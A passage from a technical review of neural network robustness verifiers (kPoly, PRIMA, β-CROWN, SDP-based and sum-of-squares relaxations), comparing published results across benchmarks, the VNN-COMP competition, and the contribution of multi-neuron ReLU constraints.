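y ≤ (x + 1)/2 = (v1 + v2)/2.

At v1 = 1 and v2 = 0, this allows y = 0.5, although the true output is 0. The convex hull in terms of v1 and v2 instead has the upper inequalities y ≤ v1 and y ≤ v2. Together they are exact at all four corners of the square, and they imply the triangle's inequality, which is their average. A ReLU with many inputs can need exponentially many such inequalities, so OptC2V adds them step by step, choosing ones that the current LP solution violates.

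OptC2V treats the values v1, v2 and so on as if they could vary independently within a box. Müller and colleagues note that this limits it to interactions across a single affine layer, while octahedral constraints can capture relations from earlier layers.

The next table gives the published results on the nine networks, again as the number of verified regions and the average seconds per image. The last column gives the number of images for which nobody found a counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more than that.

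| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Not falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
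| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 459 (346 s) | – | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | 245 (91 s) | – | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

PRIMA verified more regions than both baselines on every network. The largest gain was on the MNIST ConvSmall network, where it verified 204 more than OptC2V (201 according to the paper's text, but 204 from its table). On the ResNet, PRIMA verified all 248 images that have no known counterexample, which left no image undecided. Müller and colleagues add that this network is so heavily constrained by its training that even an exact MILP can verify it.

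On the 5×100 network, 332 images still have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Across the four fully connected networks, there are 1,234 such images.

The runtimes are harder to compare. kPoly's numbers are identical to those Singh and colleagues measured in 2019 on 10- and 14-core processors. OptC2V's come from its own paper, because its code was not public. Müller and colleagues ran the fully connected networks on a 20-core processor and the convolutional ones on a machine with a graphics card.

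This matters most for the ResNet, where PRIMA appears to be almost 50 times faster than kPoly. In the 2019 measurements, DeepPoly alone took 12 seconds per image on this network, six times as long as PRIMA's entire pipeline. So part of the speedup must come from running the bound computation on the graphics card, not just from faster hull computation.

On each of the four fully connected networks, where neither verifier used a graphics card, PRIMA verified between 59 and 116 more regions than kPoly. It was faster than kPoly on two of the networks and slower on the other two. PRIMA thus used most of the time saved by its faster hull computation to process more groups of ReLUs, and the average runtime stayed at several minutes per image.

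### Why the gains shrink on networks with robust training

Four of the nine networks were trained to be harder to fool. The two convolutional CIFAR10 networks had adversarial training, in which the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack perturbs each training image and the network learns to classify the perturbed version. The MNIST ConvBig network and the ResNet had provable training, with the DiffAI and Wong methods respectively. Provable training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and minimises that bound, so it favours weights for which simple relaxations are already tight.

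DeepPoly alone then verifies most of the images that can be verified. On MNIST ConvBig, it proves robustness for 711 of 929 images, although ε = 0.3 is more than ten times the value for the 5×100 network. A more precise verifier can gain only the images that DeepPoly leaves undecided and that have no known counterexample. Together, the two tables show how many such images there are and how many of them each verifier proved.

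| Network | Training | Remainder after DeepPoly | Proved by kPoly | Proved by PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | normal | 682 | 41% | 51% |
| MNIST 8×100 | normal | 638 | 29% | 39% |
| MNIST 5×200 | normal | 609 | 46% | 65% |
| MNIST 8×200 | normal | 652 | 38% | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | normal | 575 | 33% | 84% |
| MNIST ConvBig | provable | 79 | 32% | 81% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | adversarial | 122 | 33% | 81% |
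| CIFAR10 ConvBig | adversarial | 129 | 29% | 47% |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | provable | 5 | 40% | 100% |

kPoly proved between 29% and 46% of the remainder on the normally trained networks and between 29% and 40% on the others. So the joint constraints don't seem to work worse after robust training. There is just less left to prove. The real shares may be somewhat higher, because some images in the remainder may have counterexamples that the attacks missed, and the ResNet's five images are too few for a meaningful percentage.

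PRIMA generally proves a larger share of the remaining properties on the three smaller convolutional networks than on the fully connected ones. Robust training does not fully explain this, since the MNIST ConvSmall network was trained without it and PRIMA still proved 84% of its remaining properties. Depth may matter more, because ConvSmall has three layers, and on the fully connected networks PRIMA did better with five hidden layers than with eight.

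Müller and colleagues write that robust training makes networks easier to certify but less accurate, and they consider normally trained networks a more relevant and more difficult test. The ResNet classifies only 290 of the first 1,000 CIFAR10 images correctly, so most of its failures are errors on unperturbed images, which verification cannot fix.

### What "up to 20%, 30% and 34%" means

The abstract of the published PRIMA paper reports that PRIMA verifies robustness for up to 20%, 30% and 34% more images on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, respectively. These percentages are shares of all images tested. The 20% comes from MNIST ConvSmall, where PRIMA verifies 204 more regions than OptC2V on 1,000 images. Relative to OptC2V's 436 regions, the gain is 47%.

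The 20% gain is the largest. On the other eight ReLU networks, the gain over the better baseline is between 0.3% and 8.9% of the images.

The April 2021 preprint by Müller and colleagues reports a gain of 14% for ReLU networks instead of 20%. Its table has no row for MNIST ConvSmall, and its largest gain over kPoly and OptC2V is 96 regions, or 9.6%. The 14% matches a separate test on 100 CIFAR10 images, where PRIMA verified 57 and the verifier β-CROWN verified 43. The opening of the published paper's evaluation section still gives 14%. Several other entries changed between the versions. For example, the number of verified regions on the 8×200 network is 624 in the preprint and 612 in the published paper.

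### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Because kPoly and OptC2V handle only ReLUs, Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh networks. They used 100 MNIST images per network and chose ε so that DeepPoly would verify fewer than half of the regions.

| Activation | Network | ε | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 (0.3 s) | 61 (72.5 s) |
| tanh | 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 (0.4 s) | 52 (186.0 s) |
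| tanh | 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 (0.6 s) | 68 (170.0 s) |
| tanh | ConvSmall | 0.005 | 16 (0.4 s) | 30 (27.8 s) |
| sigmoid | 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 (0.3 s) | 53 (96.9 s) |
| sigmoid | 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 (0.5 s) | 56 (336.4 s) |
| sigmoid | 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 (1.0 s) | 73 (267.0 s) |
| sigmoid | ConvSmall | 0.014 | 30 (0.5 s) | 51 (47.0 s) |

The 34% in the abstract comes from the 9×100 tanh network, where the number of verified regions nearly tripled, from 18 to 52. The 30% comes from the 6×200 sigmoid network.

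These gains look larger than those on ReLU networks partly because the baseline is weaker. On the 5×100 ReLU network, PRIMA verifies 350 more of 1,000 images than DeepPoly, a gain of 35%, compared with 6.9% over kPoly. The choice of ε also left plenty of room for improvement. The paper doesn't report how many images were falsified for these networks, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement PRIMA achieved.

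PRIMA also refined the bounds of individual neurons on the six fully connected networks, so the joint constraints don't account for all of the gain. It verified 14 and 21 more regions on the two convolutional networks without this refinement, in less than a minute per image.

### Steering angles

Müller and colleagues also tested a network that outputs a number instead of a class. It uses NVIDIA's DAVE architecture, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image of 66 by 200 pixels. Their version has 107,032 neurons, over 27 million connections, and both ReLU and tanh activations. They trained it adversarially, with PGD, on a public driving dataset.

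For such a network, the verifier computes a range that contains every steering angle the network can output for an allowed image. The certified error is the distance from the correct angle to the furthest point in this range. The true worst-case error is at most the certified error and at least the largest error that an attack finds. Müller and colleagues evaluated every twentieth of 1,974 test images and averaged the results.

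| | ε = 1/255: GPUPoly | ε = 1/255: PRIMA | ε = 2/255: GPUPoly | ε = 2/255: PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without perturbation | 7.37° | 7.37° | 7.37° | 7.37° |
| Error found by the attack | 9.41° | 9.41° | 11.46° | 11.46° |
| Certified error | 10.35° | 10.17° | 18.35° | 17.05° |
| Width of the certified range | 5.75° | 5.30° | 19.63° | 17.03° |
| Time per image | 1.55 s | 154.2 s | 2.41 s | 239.5 s |

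For both values of ε, PRIMA closes about 19% of the gap between the certified error and the error that the attack finds, and it takes about 100 times as long as GPUPoly.

For ε = 1/255, GPUPoly's certified error is already within one degree of the attack's, and PRIMA reduces it by only 0.18°. For ε = 2/255, PRIMA reduces the certified error by 1.3°, but it is still 5.6° above the attack's. Müller and colleagues describe this result as the first precise verification of a realistic network for autonomous driving. The test shows that PRIMA's LPs remain solvable for a network of this size. But the certified range is 17° wide for a perturbation of at most two brightness levels out of 255, and most of the precision at this scale comes from GPUPoly.

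### Verifiers and benchmarks since then

These results date from 2019 to 2022, and the field has since moved to a shared test, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose website lists a first edition in 2020. Seven tools finished the 2025 edition, and neither kPoly nor PRIMA was among them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

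α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. All three use branch and bound or a related search, so given enough time they can decide properties that a single relaxation leaves open. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics card to compute linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's, splits unstable ReLUs, and adds linear inequalities called cutting planes to tighten the bounds. NeuralSAT combines an abstraction of the network with techniques from logic solvers, which learn from each failed combination of cases. PyRAT uses zonotopes and splits either the inputs or the ReLUs.

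The benchmarks have changed as well. The 2025 competition scored 25 of them, and none is one of the nine networks from the kPoly and PRIMA tests. The closest is a set of fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of house numbers. Others are much larger or do different work:

- ResNets for CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters
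- VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters
- small vision transformers
- the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex
- networks that screen sentences for chatbots, and others that control aircraft or predict power flows

The CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that plain CROWN can verify. Because CROWN's bounds are as precise as DeepPoly's, the remaining images are mostly the kind for which kPoly and PRIMA needed LPs. The time limit is 100 seconds per image. PRIMA averaged 159 to 395 seconds on the fully connected MNIST networks, which are far smaller, though it ran on a different processor from those used in the competition.

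The competition also checks for false proofs, which the 2019 and 2022 tests could detect only when an attack happened to find a counterexample. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. A tool that reports a proof of one of them almost certainly has a bug. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. Kaulen and colleagues dropped the bonus for fast tools, so speed no longer affects the score for correct answers within the time limit.

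Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the seventh competition would take place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. By then the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, could also be run from MATLAB, a commercial program. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, part of the documentation for MATLAB's 2026 release, shows engineers how to run it on the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark.

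## How much of the gain comes from the joint constraints, and how do other methods compare?

DeepPoly solves no LPs, so when kPoly or PRIMA verifies more images than DeepPoly, the gain may come from the LP, from refining the neurons' bounds, from encoding some ReLUs exactly, or from the joint constraints. Measuring the effect of the joint constraints alone requires running the same verifier with and without them.

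### kPoly with and without joint constraints

Singh and colleagues ran this test on the first 100 regions of the MNIST ConvSmall network. With k = 1, kPoly is the LP that Salman and colleagues studied, with one triangle per unstable ReLU. This LP verified 20 regions in an average of 9 seconds per image, while kPoly with joint constraints verified 35. Over all 980 images for this network, the version with joint constraints took 477 seconds on average.

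The two runs differ only in the final LP, because kPoly doesn't refine neuron bounds on convolutional networks. The 100 regions seem typical of the 980 images, since kPoly verified 35% of both. DeepPoly verified 16% of the 980, so the triangle LP adds about 4 percentage points to that, and the joint constraints add another 15. kPoly achieved this even though it used only triangles in the first of the network's three ReLU layers.

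Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test on the fully connected networks, where kPoly also refines bounds with LPs and MILPs. RefineZono, which refines bounds without joint constraints, is a rough comparison. On the 5×100 network, it verified 312 regions and kPoly verified 441. But RefineZono starts from DeepZ's zonotopes instead of DeepPoly's bounds, so the joint constraints may not explain the whole difference.

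### Switching PRIMA's components on and off

Müller and colleagues tested PRIMA's components on the same network and 100 MNIST images they used to test group size and overlap, so again at most 90 regions can be verified. In this table, all runs with joint constraints use triples and a partition size of 100.

| Joint constraints | Neuron bounds refined with | ReLUs encoded exactly in the final check | Verified regions | Time (s) |
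|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | 21 | 2.6 |
| no | – | 30 in the last layer | 23 | 4.6 |
| no | LPs | – | 27 | 24.2 |
| yes | – | – | 28 | 16.6 |
| yes | – | 30 in the last layer | 30 | 42.0 |
| yes | – | last layer | 30 | 44.0 |
| yes | – | last two layers | 35 | 117.4 |
| yes | LPs | – | 45 | 99.4 |
| yes | LPs, and MILPs for the second layer | – | 54 | 115.2 |
| yes | LPs, and MILPs for the second layer | last two layers | 60 | 189.2 |

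The triangle relaxation verifies 21 regions. Adding the joint constraints alone raises this to 28, and refining the bounds with LPs alone raises it to 27. Using both verifies 45 regions, compared with 34 if the two gains simply added up. The joint constraints therefore add 7 regions without refinement and 18 with it, and neither number alone measures their contribution.

This is probably because refinement uses the constraints many times. Without it, they enter only the final LP. Refinement also uses them to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, and tighter bounds in one layer help tighten those in the next.

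Encoding ReLUs exactly in the last layer shows no such interaction. Encoding 30 of them adds 2 regions with or without joint constraints. Encoding the last two layers adds 7 to the joint constraints' 28, but multiplies the runtime by seven. (Müller and colleagues describe 35 verified regions as an increase of almost 75%. Compared with the triangle relaxation's 21, it is 67%.)

PRIMA's full pipeline verifies 60 regions, but the table does not show how many of those regions need the joint constraints, because Müller and colleagues did not run the full pipeline with triangles in their place. The MILPs and exact encodings might verify many of the same regions without the joint constraints, or they might depend on those constraints as the LP refinement does.

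Two of the paper's experiments are also inconsistent with each other. In the runtime comparison of exact and approximate hulls, PRIMA with refinement verified 55 regions in 99.8 seconds. In the table, the run with almost the same runtime verified 45 regions, and the run that verified 54 took 115.2 seconds. Müller and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They report no comparable table for convolutional networks. PRIMA verified far more regions than kPoly on MNIST ConvSmall, but it uses more groups and encodes some ReLUs exactly. For sigmoid and tanh networks the only baseline is DeepPoly, so the results don't show how much an LP with single-neuron bounds would have gained.

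### The reviewers' complaints

NeurIPS reviewers criticized the experiments in Singh and colleagues' k-ReLU submission. Its tables appeared to cover only MNIST, although one reviewer guessed that the last row was CIFAR10 with its label missing. The submission gave time limits for the LP and MILP solvers but no total runtimes. One reviewer called the networks tiny and pointed to earlier work on a network with 107,496 hidden units. After the authors' response, another reviewer objected that 100 test images out of 10,000 were too few to conclude much, and asked for at least 1,000.

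The published version met these requests. It includes three CIFAR10 networks, one of them a ResNet with 107,496 neurons, and reports average runtimes over the correctly classified images among the first 1,000.

Other requests were met only in part:

- A reviewer wanted to see how runtime grows with width and depth. The published table has fully connected networks of four sizes, but k changes along with the size. kPoly took 307 seconds on the 5×100 network with k = 3 and only 171 seconds on the deeper 8×100 network with k = 2. PRIMA later used k = 3 throughout. Going from five to eight hidden layers then multiplied the runtime by about 1.8, and doubling the width multiplied it by about 1.4, although the wider networks also had a smaller ε and a smaller partition size.
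- A reviewer asked for comparisons with a pure LP verifier and a pure MILP verifier, to show how close kPoly comes to exact results. The test with k = 1 supplies the LP comparison for one network. Neither paper reports MILP results on the normally trained networks. PRIMA's tables give only the upper limit from attacks.
- A reviewer listed the arbitrary choice of groups as a disadvantage. The experiments with random groups partly answer this.

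One reviewer also asked why kPoly needs DeepPoly, since an LP solver could compute the octahedral constraints too. kPoly uses DeepPoly because it takes less computation than an LP solver, which would have to solve 26 LPs for each triple.

### Joint constraints against case splitting

β-CROWN, a 2021 verifier by Wang and colleagues, gets past the triangle relaxation by branch and bound. It handles many subproblems in parallel on a GPU and uses gradient steps to improve the bounds of each, much as in training a network.

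The β in the name is a multiplier for the constraint that a split adds. Suppose a subproblem requires x ≥ 0, and the verifier is computing an upper bound on an expression f. In this subproblem, f is at most f + βx for any β ≥ 0, so the verifier can drop the condition x ≥ 0, bound f + βx instead, and adjust β to make the bound as small as possible. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time.

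In the small network with x1 = p + q and x2 = p − q, the triangles bound y1 + y2 by 3, while the true maximum is 2. Splitting on x1 alone does not lower the bound, because in the case x1 ≥ 0, the input p = q = 1 gives y1 = 2 and the second triangle still allows y2 = 1. Splitting on both x1 and x2 gives a bound of at most 2 in all four cases. The single joint constraint 2y1 + 2y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 gives the same bound without any split.

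Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN on two convolutional CIFAR10 networks at ε = 2/255, using the same 100 random images as Wang and colleagues.

| Network | Neurons | Not falsified | β-CROWN | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 6,244 | 68 | 43 (209 s) | 57 (53 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 81 | 46 (234 s) | 43 (260 s) |

On CNN-A-Mix, PRIMA verified 14 more regions than β-CROWN in a quarter of the time. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified three more and was slightly faster, but a difference of three images out of 100 is too small to show which verifier is better. Both left more than a third of the possible regions there undecided. Müller and colleagues did not extend the comparison to the nine networks from the kPoly paper because the public version of β-CROWN had soundness problems on them.

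The runtimes are hard to compare because β-CROWN computes its bounds entirely on a GPU, while PRIMA solves its LPs with Gurobi, a commercial solver that runs on the CPU. Müller and colleagues call Gurobi much slower and the main bottleneck on large networks. The measured times therefore depend on the hardware and the solver as well as the precision of the relaxation. The slow solver may explain why PRIMA lost its lead on the larger network, though the two networks were also trained differently.

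The other reason is that a verifier with case splitting keeps improving as long as it runs. Its number of verified regions means little unless we know how long it ran, so a fair test must give both verifiers similar runtimes. PRIMA's runtime also depends on settings such as the number of groups, but PRIMA can't use extra time after its final check.

### Joint constraints in GPU verifiers

Müller and colleagues suggested combining their constraints with β-CROWN's GPU solver, and later verifiers took similar approaches. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues used multi-neuron relaxations to guide branch and bound. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add general cutting planes to GPU bounds, and BICCOS infers these planes from the branch-and-bound search.

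A joint constraint can enter such a bound through a multiplier, like a split. In the small network, 2 − 2y1 − 2y2 + x1 + x2 is never negative, so for any γ ≥ 0,

y1 + y2 ≤ y1 + y2 + γ(2 − 2y1 − 2y2 + x1 + x2).

The triangle relaxations bound the right side by 3 when γ = 0 and by 2.5 when γ = 1/4. When γ = 1/2, the outputs cancel and leave 1 + p, which is at most 2. Gradient steps can find a good γ without an LP solver.

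### The theoretical ceiling

More precise joint constraints cannot close the gap on every network. In the example network with the false point (1, 1), even the exact convex hull of each layer could not prove the true minimum of 1, so multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete. Mao and colleagues show that such networks exist for every polytope of allowed inputs, and that the limit remains if the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers together, or if the activations are sigmoid or tanh. They also give two ways to make these relaxations complete. One rewrites the network with a polynomial number of extra ReLUs without changing its function, which never suffices for single-neuron relaxations. The other divides the input region into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones. In the example, cutting the input square where either first-layer ReLU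 switches makes the first layer affine on each piece. The layer's outputs on each piece then form a convex set, so the false point never appears and the exact layer relaxation proves the true minimum of 1.

### Relaxing a whole layer with quadratic constraints

Newer methods capture dependencies between neurons without forming groups. They mostly target changes to the image whose Euclidean length is at most ρ, so the allowed inputs form a ball instead of a box.

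Joint constraints on small groups of ReLUs give loose bounds when the inputs fill a ball. If the inputs of 100 ReLUs fill a ball of radius 1 around zero, each output satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ |x|, so the squares of the outputs add up to at most 1 and the outputs add up to at most 10. An LP that includes the ball constraint but relaxes each ReLU separately with a triangle bounds the sum of the outputs by 55. Adding joint constraints on every possible triple lowers this bound only to 33.9, because each group covers just three of the 100 inputs. A single constraint that the squares of all the outputs add up to at most 1 gives the exact bound of 10.

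Semidefinite relaxations use constraints of this kind. They treat each product of two variables as a new variable and require the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues. Solving such problems directly takes too long for large networks. SDP-CROWN (2025) derives linear bounds from the semidefinite relaxation and propagates them layer by layer, as DeepPoly does. To derive these bounds, it encloses a layer's ReLU inputs in an axis-aligned ellipsoid.

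Such an ellipsoid can lose most of the relation between two neurons. Let x1 = p + 0.1q and x2 = p − 0.1q, where p² + q² ≤ 1. The difference x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.2, but any axis-parallel ellipse containing these inputs allows a difference of at least 2. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep this information by also requiring the ReLU inputs to have the form Wv + b for some v in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This would normally require a large semidefinite constraint. They replace it with a simpler sufficient condition, which compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with a weighted sum of the other entries in its row. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the bounds are sound but looser than those of the full semidefinite relaxation.

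Their table covers fourteen networks, and the gains are largest on the five that were not trained to limit how much their outputs change when the input changes. On these five, the method used the new constraint only in the first layer. Each entry below is the percentage of test images that a method verified.

| Network | ρ | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting | Upper limit from attacks |
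|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR10, normal training | 8/255 | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

Even without case splitting, the affine-image method verified more images than the two verifiers that split cases. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image, while BICCOS took 104 to 147 seconds with a limit of 150.

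BICCOS, the baseline with cutting planes, beat β-CROWN by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the fourteen networks, so its additional inequalities hardly helped for Euclidean perturbations. This is only weak evidence about joint constraints like PRIMA's, because BICCOS does not build its inequalities from the convex hulls of ReLU groups. Chiu and colleagues include neither k-ReLU nor PRIMA among their baselines. The robustness tests of kPoly and PRIMA limit the change to each pixel separately, and Chiu and colleagues derive a version of their method for that setting but do not test it. The table therefore does not show how the affine-image method compares with joint constraints in the setting for which k-ReLU and PRIMA were built.

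### Sums of squares for pairs of ReLUs

A related line of work asks when a semidefinite relaxation is exact. A ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y − x ≥ 0 and y(y − x) = 0, and these three conditions describe it completely. To prove that an expression is never negative, one can write it as a sum of squares plus terms that the conditions make non-negative. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and set t = 2y − x. The equation y(y − x) = 0 gives t² = x², so

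1 − t = ½(1 − t)² + ½(1 − x²).

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so 2y − x ≤ 1, which is the upper inequality of the triangle relaxation. A semidefinite program can search for such proofs if the polynomials have bounded degree.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, consider networks with a single ReLU layer and a box of inputs. They prove that polynomials of degree up to four give the exact bound under three main conditions:

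- Each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other unstable ReLU.
- The two ReLUs of a pair depend on their shared inputs only through one common number.
- Whatever the value of the shared inputs, each ReLU's other inputs can still make it active or inactive.

In one example, x1 = a + r and x2 = b + r, where a and b lie in [−2, 2] and the shared input r lies in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of y1 + y2 − x2 is 4. An LP with the two triangles gives 5, because it allows both outputs to be too large at once. The sum-of-squares relaxation gives 4.

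A 2-ReLU relaxation also gives 4 here, since the octahedral constraints describe the possible pairs (x1, x2) exactly. More generally, if ReLUs in different pairs share no inputs, the convex hull of the layer is the product of the pairs' hulls. Relaxing each pair jointly then gives the layer's convex hull, provided the input regions are exact. So in this setting the sum-of-squares relaxation matches the best 2-ReLU relaxation.

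The conditions are narrow and exclude even the diamond example, where x1 = p + q and x2 = p − q depend on two different combinations of the shared inputs. In a fully connected layer, where every ReLU normally uses every input, the first condition fails with three or more unstable ReLUs.
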